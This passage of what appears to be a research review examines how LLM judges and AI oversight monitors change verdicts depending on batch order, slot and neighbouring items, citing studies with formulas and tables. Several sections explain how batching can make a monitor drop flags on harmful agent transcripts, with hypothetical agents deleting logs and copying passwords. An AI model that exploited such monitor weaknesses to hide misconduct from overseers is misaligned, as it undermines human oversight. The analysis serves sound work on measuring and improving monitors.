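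It is plausible that a monitor would make some of the same errors when its batches change, since some transcripts are hard in any format. In Figalová and colleagues' repeated runs, nearly three-quarters of the missed papers were the same. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much a monitor's errors overlap across different batches of agent transcripts.

### Why small changes in score flip many decisions

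Xie and Alanwar use a simple model to explain why so many decisions can change while accuracy barely moves. The judge gives each item a score on a hidden scale and flags the item if the score exceeds a threshold. Scores vary between items, and the score of a single item also varies from batch to batch. Let $D$ be the share of the total variance that comes from the batch. If the scores of an item in two random batches follow a joint normal distribution, their correlation is $1 - D$. When the threshold is at the median, so that the judge flags half the items, the two decisions differ with probability

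$$F = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}.$$

If the batch contributes 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip, rising to 14.4% if it contributes 10%. The flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the batch's share of the variance. An item flips only when the batch moves its score across the threshold, so the items at risk are those within a typical shift of the threshold. Doubling the typical shift roughly doubles their number, and the size of a typical shift is a standard deviation, which is the square root of a variance.

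The loss in AUROC is roughly proportional to $D$ itself. Random shifts sometimes put a harmless item above a harmful one, but they also correct some pairs that were in the wrong order, and for small shifts these changes nearly cancel. The table shows the loss for a judge whose AUROC would be 0.80 if batch effects were averaged out. Here $D$ is the share of variance within each class (harmful or harmless), and the flip rates apply to a class whose median is at the threshold.

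| Share of variance from the batch | Decisions that flip | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.799 |
| 4% | 9.0% | 0.795 |
| 10% | 14.4% | 0.788 |

A developer who saw AUROC fall from 0.80 to 0.79 would probably ignore it, yet one decision in seven could depend on the batch.

When Xie and Alanwar fitted the model to their small judges, $D$ was between 0.06 and 0.24 on harm and grading, and below 0.01 on star ratings. The model assumes that batches shift every item by the same typical amount, but some items in the data appear to shift more than others. Even so, after being fitted to pairs of batches, the model predicted how many items would receive mixed decisions over six batches with an average error of 0.4 points.

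Monitors usually flag few items, so their threshold is far above the median, where fewer scores are close enough to cross it. In the model, for small $D$, this multiplies the flip rate by about $e^{-h^2/2}$, where $h$ is the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations. The monitor in the example flags 2.8% of transcripts, so $h$ is about 1.9. If the batch contributed 10% of the variance, only about 2.2% of decisions would flip. However, half of those flips would be lost flags, all from the 2.8% of transcripts that were originally flagged. About four in ten flags would disappear in another batch, compared with one in seven for a judge that flags half of its items.

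This calculation assumes normally distributed scores. A monitor that scored most harmful transcripts far above the threshold would lose fewer flags. Still, the calculation suggests that a low overall flip rate is weak evidence that a monitor's flags are stable.

### Steady AUROC, shifting flag rates

In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, batching changed the small models' AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on the harm and grading tasks. The change was larger than chance would explain for six of the ten combinations of model and task, but few validation checks would reject a judge over a difference of this size.

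The flag rate sometimes changed much more. The table compares single-item grading with batches of 25 on the harm task for eight of the nine models.

| Model | AUROC alone | AUROC in batches | Flagged alone | Flagged in batches | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.781 | 0.777 | 58% | 60% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.827 | 0.835 | 49% | 31% | 19.7% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.824 | 0.834 | 59% | 43% | 19.5% |
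| GLM-4-9B | 0.805 | 0.772 | 48% | 48% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.793 | 0.804 | 62% | 61% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.760 | 0.815 | 64% | 50% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.837 | 0.869 | 54% | 45% | 10.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.800 | 0.857 | 66% | 49% | 17.9% |

Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of the 2,000 comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches, a difference of about 360 comments, but its AUROC rose slightly. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score drops by an equal amount, even if hundreds of items fall below a fixed threshold. GLM-4-9B's flag rate stayed at 48% while 16% of its decisions changed, so a developer who tracked only the flag rate would have missed those changes.

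The four larger models appear to judge harm better in batches, with AUROC gains of 0.011 to 0.057. Most of this gain comes from having fewer ties, since AUROC counts a tie between a harmful and a harmless comment as half a success. These models put 36 to 52% of comments on the same level of the five-level scale when they graded them alone, and 21 to 39% when they graded them in batches. Xie and Alanwar also computed AUROC from the probabilities that the models gave to each level, which produce no ties. Measured this way, batching changed AUROC by between −0.023 and +0.012 across harm and grading. A test on labelled data would still have shown better results for batching on harm, although a new random batch changed 8 to 15% of these models' decisions.

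### Are single-item verdicts any better?

A defender of batching can reply that a changed verdict is not necessarily worse. Grading an item alone is also a way of presenting it, with its own biases, and the resulting verdict may be no more accurate.

Xie and Alanwar's data partly support this. They graded every item in 15 random batches and adjusted the threshold so that batched grading gave as many positive decisions as single-item grading. On average, the single-item decision then differed from the majority of 13 batches on 10.4% of items, while the decision from one further batch differed from such a majority on 11.0%. By this measure, the single-item decision was about as far from the typical batched decision as any one batch's decision was. They also compared single-item decisions with the majority of all 15 batches without adjusting the threshold. In four of the ten combinations of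 model and task, the batched majority matched the human label on more than half of the items where the two disagreed, and on 83% in one of the four.

Fagerberg and colleagues' results point the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash found more of the relevant references when it judged them in batches than when it judged them one at a time, even though the procedure for correcting the human labels, if anything, favoured single-item grading. When GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted a human label in all ten single-item runs, two reviewers rechecked the reference, and they changed five labels as a result.

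If an item has a correct answer, a flip shows that one of the two verdicts is wrong, though not necessarily the batched one. The formula for the flip rate $F$ implies that the two formats' error rates, $e_A$ and $e_B$, add up to at least $F$, so their average is at least $F/2$. A judge that changes 16% of its decisions between two formats must therefore be wrong at least 8% of the time on average, and a developer can establish this without any labels. Ambiguous items, such as a comment that reasonable people read differently, may have no correct answer. For those, a flip shows that the judge's verdict is not stable across formats.

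Pipal and colleagues also defend batching by noting that the error from it is smaller than the disagreement between the human coders, which ranged from 6 to 21%. But disagreement between coders counts every tweet on which two people chose different labels, whereas a loss of accuracy is a net figure, in which corrected errors offset new ones. The coders' disagreement should instead be compared with the share of labels that change under batching. Pipal and colleagues don't report that share, but Xie and Alanwar found shares of 11 to 22% for small models on other tasks, which is about as large as the disagreement between these coders.

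People can be even less consistent. In Figalová and colleagues' study, the lead reviewer missed 54 eligible papers and a team of four assistants missed 56, but only six papers were missed by both. Their decisions therefore differed on 98 of the 316 eligible papers. The true overlap is probably larger, because papers that every screener rejected at the first stage were never read in full and so could not be counted. Even so, replacing one human reviewer with a batched judge might not make an organisation's decisions any more arbitrary.

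Even when single-item and batched grading are equally accurate, single-item verdicts are easier to audit. A single-item verdict depends only on the item, the instructions and the model, apart from a little rounding noise and any deliberate randomness. If someone challenges it, an auditor can rerun the prompt, change one part of the item and see whether the verdict changes. To reproduce a batched verdict, the auditor also needs the other items in their original order, and those items may have influenced the verdict even if they have nothing to do with the case.

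### Which uses can tolerate flips?

Changed verdicts matter most when each verdict has its own consequences. A student who loses a mark because of the other answers in the batch isn't helped when another student gains one. The same applies to a user whose comment is removed from a site. Similarly, when an overseer decides which transcripts a person will read, a harmful transcript that loses its flag may never be read, and an extra flag on a harmless transcript doesn't make up for that.

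Rare harms make the problem worse and harder to detect. In one of Qu and colleagues' tasks, only one of the 100 documents was relevant, so missing it would lower accuracy by just one percentage point. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the monitoring example would contain about ten harmful ones, too few to measure how often their verdicts change. In one of Hida and colleagues' literature reviews, batching made more decisions worse than better, yet the summary score rose.

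Estimates about a whole population can stay accurate despite many more flips, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If a researcher wants the share of tweets that mention a topic, even a flip rate of 15% does little harm so long as equal numbers of tweets enter and leave the category. The large savings from batching are then a good reason to use it, provided two conditions hold.

The flag rate can change even when accuracy does not. A researcher who used Gemma-4-E4B to measure how much of a comment section is harmful would report 49% with one format and 31% with the other. Comparisons between groups can also change. In an earlier run on 2,000 random comments, the same model flagged 58% of comments aimed at a racial group and 44% of those aimed at a religious one when it read them singly. In batches, it flagged 35% and 30%, so the gap shrank from 14 points to 5. GLM-4-9B instead flagged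 more of the comments about race in batches, 55% compared with 49% singly. These are rough estimates from a few hundred comments per group, but they show that the effect of batching can differ between kinds of items.

The second condition is that the errors in a batch are not too closely correlated. Hida and colleagues caution that decisions from the same prompt may be correlated, which would make the usual margins of error too narrow. If a judge codes 100,000 tweets in batches of 100 and tends to be strict or lenient with a whole batch, the errors average out over 1,000 prompts rather than 100,000 independent decisions.

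A developer can find out which situation applies by measuring how often verdicts flip between random batches and between batch and single-item grading, alongside the effect of trivial changes, as Xie and Alanwar recommend. These measurements don't need correct answers, so the developer can use the judge's real workload instead of a small labelled sample. If batch and single-item grading give different decisions, the developer can learn which is more accurate by labelling only the items on which they disagree, because the other items add equally to both error rates. In the monitoring example, that means labelling at most 440 transcripts instead of 10,000.

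## Is it an item's position or its neighbours that change the verdict?

A developer can see from the flip rate between random batches that verdicts are unstable, but not what to fix, because an item's slot, its neighbours and their order all change at once. If only the order and the slot mattered, the developer could shuffle each batch several times and combine the verdicts. If the choice of neighbours also matters, shuffling the same batch can't remove the whole effect.

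### Position bias in pairs

Research on this question began with pairs of answers. *Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. To test for it, a researcher asks the judge to compare answers A and B twice, once in each order. A judge with a stable preference picks the same answer both times, while a judge that picks whichever answer comes first is deciding by position.

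*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports strong position bias in every judge it covers, with most favouring the first answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 12 judges on 22 tasks, presenting answers in lists as well as pairs. They measured whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether it keeps that verdict when the order changes, and, if it doesn't, whether it favours one position. Reversals were more common when the two answers were close in quality.

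A judge can reverse many verdicts without favouring either position on average. Suppose it picks the first-listed answer in both orders for a share $f$ of pairs, and the second-listed answer in both orders for a share $b$. The flip rate is $f + b$. On every other pair the same answer wins twice, so each position wins once. Leaving ties aside, the first-listed answer wins a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(f - b)$ of all comparisons, and the *net position bias* is the distance of that share from one half:

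$$\text{net bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|f - b|.$$

If $f$ and $b$ are both 20%, the net bias is zero but the judge reverses 40% of its verdicts.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the net bias of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. The net bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. By the formula, GPT-5.4 must have reversed at least 17% of its verdicts and Qwen 3 8B at least 38%. The minimum is below 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but a low net bias does not rule out a high flip rate.

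Newer and larger models tend to be less biased, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4-mini, whose net bias of 0.013 was far below that of the full GPT-5.4. Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models would stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038.

Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest net biases in the study, yet both agreed with themselves almost perfectly when they judged the same comparisons again.

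The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on order for 908 pairs from SummEval, a collection of news summaries. The model chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of those pairs and the first in both orders for only one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a net bias of 0.041 for the same model. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge with little position bias on one task will have little on another.

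Even strong models can be very unstable when judging long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that when the two texts in a pair swapped positions, GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 46.0% of pairs in one collection and 55.6% in another, compared with the 50% expected from random verdicts.

### From pairs to batches

Swapping a pair leaves each answer with the same neighbour, so any reversal of the verdict comes entirely from position. In a list or batch, an item's neighbours can change too. For lists, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports the most position bias when a judge writes a ranking directly, and the least when it first compares the items in pairs.

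*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) found that when models ranked recommendations, a low average bias towards particular positions did not guarantee consistent preferences when the order changed. Similarly, a judge comparing two items can have a low net bias towards either position but still often change its verdict when the items are swapped.

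In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) studied batches in which each item gets its own score. For each search query, a model graded 100 passages from 0 to 3. Each prompt contained 20 passages and an instruction to evaluate every passage independently. They shuffled the 100 passages ten times before dividing them into prompts, so positions, neighbours and order all changed.

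Five fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B ranked the passages about equally well, scoring 0.449 to 0.459 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant passages near the top. Frohmann and colleagues kept only the passages that a model scored above a fixed cut-off, and compared the sets kept after two different shuffles. The overlap, meaning the passages in both sets as a share of those in either, was 66% for the least stable version and 84% for the most stable. GPT-5.4 ranked the passages better than all five, at 0.468, but its overlap was 71%.

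Frohmann and colleagues also had the models score several responses to the same request. Such scores can decide which response becomes the preferred example and which the rejected one in another model's training data, which makes the scorer an overseer. With GPT-5.4 as the scorer, the choice of preferred and rejected responses differed between two shuffles 49% of the time. That figure depends heavily on how ties are broken, because GPT-5.4 gave equal scores to nearly half of the pairs of responses. Leaving tied responses in their input order raised it to 85%. Some of the change is also ordinary variation between runs, which they measured for GPT-5.4 on only three queries.

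To find the cause, they examined how the untuned Qwen3-4B's score for a single passage varied across shuffles. The average effects of the passage's slot and of which of the five prompts it landed in explained less than a fifth of the variance. They say the rest is consistent with influence from the other passages in the prompt. But every shuffle changed both the neighbours and their order, so this experiment can't separate the effect of which passages were present from the effect of their order.

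In another test they removed one of the 100 passages and added a new one at the end. The ten highest-ranked of the remaining 99 passages changed for 75% of queries, though average ranking quality stayed the same. The change in neighbours may not be the only cause, because every passage after the removed one also moved up a slot, and some moved into the previous prompt.

Frohmann and colleagues' clearest evidence that neighbours matter comes from grouping the same 100 passages in different ways. A conventional search engine had already ranked the passages. When the first prompt held its top 20, the second prompt the next 20, and so on, the untuned model's ranking quality was 0.370. Dealing the passages out in turn, so that each prompt held a mix of high- and low-ranked ones, raised quality to 0.422. Reversing the order without mixing lowered it from 0.370 to 0.347. Frohmann and colleagues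 explain that a grade of 2 means different things in a prompt full of strong passages and in one full of weak passages, so grades from different prompts are hard to merge.

### Holding the neighbours fixed

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, separated the effect of a document's neighbours from the effect of the order in which the documents appear. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to reason about a batch of documents and then list the relevant ones. For each query, they picked one relevant document and had the model judge it 30 times under each of three conditions: repeating the same prompt, shuffling the same documents, and drawing new neighbours and shuffling them all.

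| What changed between repeats | Variance, batches of 2 | Variance, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except random sampling | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Arrangement of the documents | 0.076 | 0.103 |
| Arrangement and choice of neighbours | 0.083 | 0.113 |

Each row adds one source of variation, so subtracting one row from the next isolates that source. In batches of ten, rearranging the items added 0.041 to the variance, or 36% of the total, and new neighbours added 0.010, or 9%. Most of the rest came from random sampling, which is absent when the judge always picks the most probable token. Excluding sampling, arrangement accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in batches of ten and new neighbours for one-fifth. In batches of two, the split is closer to two-thirds and one-third. The share of correct verdicts stayed between 0.26 and 0.28 throughout.

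Huang and colleagues call these shares a heuristic because the sources are not fully independent. The first two rows are also based on a single set of neighbours per query.

Some of the influence of neighbours may be legitimate. Huang and colleagues give the example of a query about the role of sea otters in kelp forests. One passage says that sea urchins can devastate kelp forests unless predators control them, but doesn't mention otters. Its relevance is clear only when read with another passage, which says that otters eat the urchins. A judge that changes its verdict on the first passage after seeing the second may be responding to relevant information.

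### Separating order, slot and membership

Huang and colleagues' "arrangement" still combines the item's own position with the order of the items around it. Xie and Alanwar also separated these two in the grading and harm tasks described earlier. They started from a random batch of 25 items and made four kinds of change to it.

To give an item new neighbours without moving it, they built new batches from items that had held the same slots in other batches. The fourteenth item stayed fourteenth, but all 24 of its neighbours were new. Changing the neighbours always changed their order too, because the old neighbours' order has no meaning for new ones.

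The table shows the design and Qwen3-8B's flip rates on the grading task. $T$ is the contribution of order, $S$ that of slot and $M$ that of membership. $I$ is the interaction of slot and membership, which would arise, for example, if certain neighbours lowered a grade only when the item came late in the batch.

| Change to the batch | Order | Slot | Membership | What the flip rate contains | Decisions changed |
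|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the other items | new | same | same | $T$ | about 7.5% |
| Reorder the whole batch | new | new | same | $T + S + I$ | 11.5% |
| Bring in new neighbours | new | same | new | $T + M + I$ | 10.1% |
| Draw a new random batch | new | new | new | $T + S + M + I$ | 12.1% |

The sums hold because a factor that stays the same contributes equally to both verdicts and so cancels out of their difference. For a yes-or-no decision, half the flip rate equals the variance that the changed factors add, and variances from independently drawn factors can be summed. The interaction appears whenever the slot or the membership changes, since either change produces a new combination.

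The components follow by subtraction:

$$M = 12.1 - 11.5 = 0.6, \qquad S = 12.1 - 10.1 = 2.0,$$

$$I = 11.5 + 10.1 - 12.1 - 7.5 = 2.0.$$

In this example, bringing in new neighbours changed 10.1% of decisions, but reordering the old ones already changed 7.5%. Order therefore accounts for 7.5 of the 10.1 points, and simply swapping neighbours would make their effect look larger than it is.

Flip rates depend on how many items lie near the threshold, so Xie and Alanwar also split the batch's share of the variance in the judge's hidden score, $D$ in their threshold model, into parts. The next table gives the range and mean of each part across the five small models and two tasks.

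| Component | Share of the difference in hidden scores | Share of changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 0.42–0.69 (mean 0.56) | 0.62–0.80 (mean 0.73) |
| Slot | 0.09–0.32 (mean 0.22) | 0.05–0.17 (mean 0.12) |
| Membership | 0.01–0.25 (mean 0.15) | 0.00–0.14 (mean 0.08) |
| Slot and membership combined | −0.07–0.18 (mean 0.07) | −0.02–0.16 (mean 0.07) |

A true variance can't be negative. The few negative estimates are small, and their margins of error include zero.

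Order's share is larger in the last column because the number of flips grows roughly with the square root of the variance. If order contributes 56% of the variance, changing order alone should produce about $\sqrt{0.56}$, or 75%, of the flips, close to the measured 73%. For the same reason, removing a membership effect that contributes 15% of the variance would remove only about 8% of the flips.

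An item's own position explains less than half of the difference between batches. The largest part comes from reordering the other items while the item stays in place. This is still an influence of the neighbours, since reordering 24 identical texts would change nothing, but the neighbours' order matters more than which texts they are. The order component also includes rounding noise, but reordering the neighbours changed about 11% of decisions, far more than rounding noise alone.

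The results are similar for the larger models where Xie and Alanwar could break down the difference between batches. Order and slot accounted for most of the difference for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-32B. The difference for Gemma-4-31B was too small to break down reliably.

### Why the first slot is steadier

Xie and Alanwar held items in place and reordered only their neighbours. This changed 4.0% of decisions for items in the first slot, and between 9.9% and 11.8% for items in each of the 7th, 13th, 19th and 25th slots.

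One reason is that no verdicts come before the first one, so only the other items' texts can influence it. A second possible reason is that a decoder-only model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so it processes the first item's text without any neighbour in view, but later items' texts with the earlier items in view. Xie and Alanwar's reordering test doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

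The 7th slot is already about as sensitive as the 25th, so the effect doesn't keep growing with the number of earlier items. Order can also matter without earlier verdicts. In Frohmann and colleagues' experiments with open models, every slot on the answer sheet held the same placeholder grade of 0, and the scores still changed with the order of the passages.

A developer who put each item first once, because verdicts are steadier in that slot, would need as many prompts as grading each item alone would take, and the prompts would be longer.

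### How certain is the membership effect?

The first slot also skews the estimate of the membership effect. Before running the experiment, Xie and Alanwar chose to estimate the order effect from items held in five slots, including the first. The first slot therefore got a fifth of the weight, although only one item in 25 occupies it. Reordering has little effect there, so the weighting understated the effect of order and overstated the effect of membership.

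Xie and Alanwar's original measure combined membership with its interaction with the slot, and gave a share of 0.22 to 0.44. It passed the test they had set in advance, which required a clearly positive effect on at least two tasks for at least three models. When they weighted the slots correctly, the share fell to 0.10 to 0.30 and only one model passed on two tasks. Adding data from other items that happened to keep their slots brought the count back to three. They call the result borderline.

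The separate effect of membership, $M$, doesn't depend on those five slots. It comes from comparing new random batches with reordered versions of the same batch. It was positive in all ten combinations of model and task, but clearly different from zero in only six, or five after allowing for items in the same prompt being related.

For a better estimate, Xie and Alanwar ran a follow-up experiment in which they graded every batch from two of the random shuffles in nine different orders. Comparing two orders of the same batch shows the effect of order and slot, and comparing orders of different batches adds the effect of membership. Membership accounted for 0.11 to 0.22 of the difference in hidden scores, with every margin of error above zero. Its effect on decisions was small, as items flipped only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points more often between different batches than between two orders of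 the same batch. They designed this experiment after seeing the main results and set no pass mark for it, but it uses far more data, and there is little reason to doubt that membership has some effect in these models.

### What shuffling can't remove

Suppose a developer has a judge grade the same batch in $m$ random orders and averages the results. The variance that remains between batches is

$$M + \frac{T + S + I}{m}.$$

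Averaging over $m$ orders reduces the variance from order, slot and the interaction, because each new order is a fresh draw of all three. It doesn't reduce the variance from membership, because the same items share the prompt every time. If membership accounts for 17% of the variance, which is Xie and Alanwar's pooled estimate, averaging over nine orders leaves 26% of the original variance, and no number of orders can leave less than 17%. Verdict flips fall more slowly than the variance, and majority votes over nine orders still left more than half of them.

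The 17% applies to random batches. Batches of 24 randomly chosen comments usually have similar mixes of mild and harmful ones, which limits how much the choice of neighbours can matter. Real batches are often less mixed. Frohmann and colleagues found that grouping similarly ranked passages in a prompt can change a judge's grades enough to lower its ranking quality. A monitor that reads transcripts as they arrive might likewise receive 20 from the same user or kind of job. Nobody appears to have measured the membership effect for agent transcripts, and it could be larger there than in random batches of comments.

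A developer who tests a monitor only by shuffling fixed batches would miss the effect of neighbours, because each transcript would always be judged with the same others. The verdicts could look stable even if all of them depended on those neighbours. To detect the dependence, the developer has to test the same transcript with different neighbours, and vary them as much as the monitor's real batches vary.

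## Which way do neighbours push a verdict, and by what route?

Experiments with random batches show little about which way neighbours push a verdict, because an item in a random batch gets harsh neighbours about as often as mild ones. When a batch is lopsided, as when all 25 transcripts come from one misbehaving agent, the developer needs to know whether the monitor will flag a borderline transcript too easily or miss it.

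### Three predictions for one transcript

Suppose a monitor scores transcripts from 1 to 10 for suspicion and flags those that score 5 or more. In one mildly suspicious transcript, an agent opened a configuration file it didn't need. This transcript scores 5 when judged alone. The developer then puts it in a batch with 24 transcripts in which agents deleted logs and copied passwords.

*Assimilation* shifts a verdict towards the neighbours, so the mild transcript would look worse and might score 7. *Contrast* shifts it away from them, so the same transcript would look harmless by comparison and might score 3. A *tacit quota* is a tendency to flag a middling share of any batch, whatever it contains. The mild transcript would be the most likely to go unflagged, because its 24 neighbours are stronger candidates.

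Contrast and a quota both predict that the mild transcript loses its flag, so this batch doesn't distinguish between them. A batch with 24 neighbours that each score 6 when judged alone would. Almost every transcript in that batch qualifies for a flag, so a quota would still push some below the threshold. Contrast would have little effect, because the neighbours are only slightly worse than the mild transcript.

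Some judges also become generally stricter or more lenient when they judge items in a batch, regardless of what the neighbours are like. This shift is easy to mistake for one of the other effects.

### Threshold priming

The best direct evidence for contrast comes from studies in which people grade search results for relevance. In 2013, Falk Scholer and colleagues found that people who had first graded poor results gave higher grades to the results that followed. This effect is called *threshold priming* because the early results seem to set the standard for the later ones.

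In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models. They used ten queries from a public collection in which human assessors had graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact answer). For each query, they put several passages graded 2 at the end of two batches. One batch opened with irrelevant passages and the other with passages graded 3. They had the model grade each batch in a single prompt and repeated this 20 times per query with new passages.

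The table shows the average grade for the closing passages over the ten queries. The shorter batches had four opening and four closing passages, and the longer ones had eight of each.

| Model | Short batch, after irrelevant passages | Short batch, after highly relevant passages | Long batch, after irrelevant passages | Long batch, after highly relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.86 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
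| GPT-4o | 1.67 | 1.08 | 2.06 | 1.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.07 | 1.68 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2.04 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.75 |

In short batches, all four models graded the same passages 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on a three-point scale when they came after highly relevant ones. In long batches, the effect grew for GPT-4o, shrank for Llama-2-13B and disappeared on average for Llama-2-70B.

That last average combines large effects in opposite directions, and the direction depended on the query's subject even with the model, prompt and batch size fixed. In long batches, Llama-2-70B showed significant assimilation on five queries and significant contrast on two. On a query about the daily life of Thai people, its average grade was 0.94 after irrelevant passages and 0.51 after highly relevant ones. On a query about pneumonia, its average grade was 1.91 after irrelevant passages and 2.33 after highly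 relevant ones.

Chen and colleagues didn't have the models grade the closing passages alone, so their results don't show whether poor opening passages raised the later grades or good ones lowered them. The opening passages also came with the model's own grades, so either the texts or those grades could have caused the shift.

All four models are now old. A follow-up by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, tests whether telling a model to adopt a personality reduces priming. It covers GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models on 49 queries. A highly agreeable persona reduced the measured effect in all eight set-ups for both Llama 3 models, but in none for GPT-3.5. The study doesn't establish which way priming pushes judgments in these models, because it averages the absolute difference between the two batches.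 Random variation alone would make that average positive.

### A conversation full of earlier verdicts

Some judges assess items one at a time in a single conversation, so each new item follows the earlier items and their verdicts. In *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) tested how this history affects the next verdict.

The judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy, with 21 test items in each area. They saw each item either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers already filled in. These answers were all sensible, and were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit ran each condition ten times on twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and collected about 84,000 responses.

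Temkit's bias score compares how often the model gives a target answer after a history with how often it gives that answer when the item is judged alone. The target is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two histories. The table converts these scores into changes in the share of "yes" answers.

| Earlier answers | Published bias score | Change in the share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
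| 90% "no" | −0.113 (for "no") | +11 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 (for "no") | +10 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 (for "yes") | +5 points |

Temkit describes the overall result as a drift towards "no", but the formula implies the opposite, since a negative score for "no" means fewer "no" answers. Other results in the paper also show shifts towards "yes". GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments in all ten runs when it saw them alone, and approved all five in every run after ten turns of mostly "no". In a separate code review test, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" probabilities of 0.13 and 0.14 without a history, and both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories raised these probabilities.

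On this reading, the data show a general shift towards approval plus some contrast effect. Every kind of history made the judges more lenient on average, and a run of rejections did so by about 6 points more than a run of approvals.

Temkit also separates *congruent* items, whose expected answer matches the history, from *incongruent* ones. Agreement with the history's majority answer rose by 5.5 points for congruent items and fell by 11.6 points for incongruent ones. Temkit calls the rise assimilation and the fall contrast, and adds that contrast here mostly means resistance to the history.

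The general shift towards "yes" can explain much of this split. Two-thirds of the test items have "yes" as their expected answer, because Temkit coded the ambiguous ones that way. If a judge says "yes" more often after any history, its answers on those items will agree more with a "yes" history and less with a "no" history, which produces opposite signs without any assimilation. Verdicts on the clearly bad items, whose expected answer was "no", hardly moved on average.

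The length of the history made almost no difference. Across 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns, the correlation between length and bias score was −0.001. This fits Xie and Alanwar's finding that four neighbours already cause most of the difference from single-item grading. But Temkit has no data for one to four turns, so the effect could reach its full size after a single verdict. In the code-review test, however, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" rose by a further 0.04 to 0.13 between 5 and 50 turns.

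Most of the shift seems to come from the earlier judgements rather than the length of the conversation. When Temkit replaced the 50 evenly split judgements with 50 trivia questions and repeated the code-review items, the bias score shrank from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Another experiment placed five turns of mostly "no" at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced conversation of 50 turns. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, and Temkit concludes that five biased turns are enough wherever they appear. However, balanced histories of the same length had produced scores of −0.30 and −0.45 for the same two models on the same items, so the experiment can't show that the five turns added anything.

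The effect was about twice as large, relative to the spread of the scores, for items a model was unsure about when it judged them alone. Larger models usually had smaller average scores, though GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 still showed a clear effect. Qwen3 4B's average score had the opposite sign.

### Do judges keep to a quota?

In the literature-screening experiment, batching made Llama-3.3-70B more inclusive in reviews with few relevant studies and stricter in the one balanced review, which suggests a quota. Other experiments don't show a consistent shift towards the middle.

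*Close to Human-Level Agreement* (Matter, Grinberg and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label posts from a forum for "incels" (men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate) as non-violent, explicitly violent or implicitly violent. GPT-4 labelled the posts in batches of 10 to 200, and batch size significantly changed its sensitivity to violence. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary of the result, it labelled posts as violent less often in larger batches.

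Only about 16% of the posts in the study were violent. If GPT-4 had been aiming for a middling share of violent verdicts, larger batches should not have moved that share further from the middle. Assimilation could explain the shift, since most of a violent post's neighbours are harmless. So could a general shift towards leniency, or *dilution*, in which a judge misses something because of the amount of text around it. Larger batches add both neighbours and length, so this experiment can't separate these explanations.

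Batching also didn't move Xie and Alanwar's own flag rates towards 50%. On the grading task, it lowered the share of answers that Qwen3-4B marked correct from 43% to 34%, and GLM-4-9B's share from 47% to 41%. On the harm task, it slightly raised Qwen3-4B's flag rate, which was already above half. Some models might still follow a quota, but this isn't a general rule.

### Separating the texts from the earlier verdicts

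Temkit and Chen and colleagues both changed the earlier items and the verdicts on them together. Xie and Alanwar separated the influence of the items' text from that of the verdicts, which they call the text and verdict channels, by editing a model's answer while the model was still writing it.

They placed a target item in the thirteenth or last slot of a batch of 25. After the model wrote its list of verdicts, they cut the list just before the target's digit. They could then change either the neighbours' texts or the earlier verdicts and measure the probabilities for the target's digit, without letting the model revise anything it had written.

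The replacement material came from a second batch with the same target in the same slot but different neighbours. In the table, A is the original batch and B is the second. The percentages cover the five small models on the harm and grading tasks.

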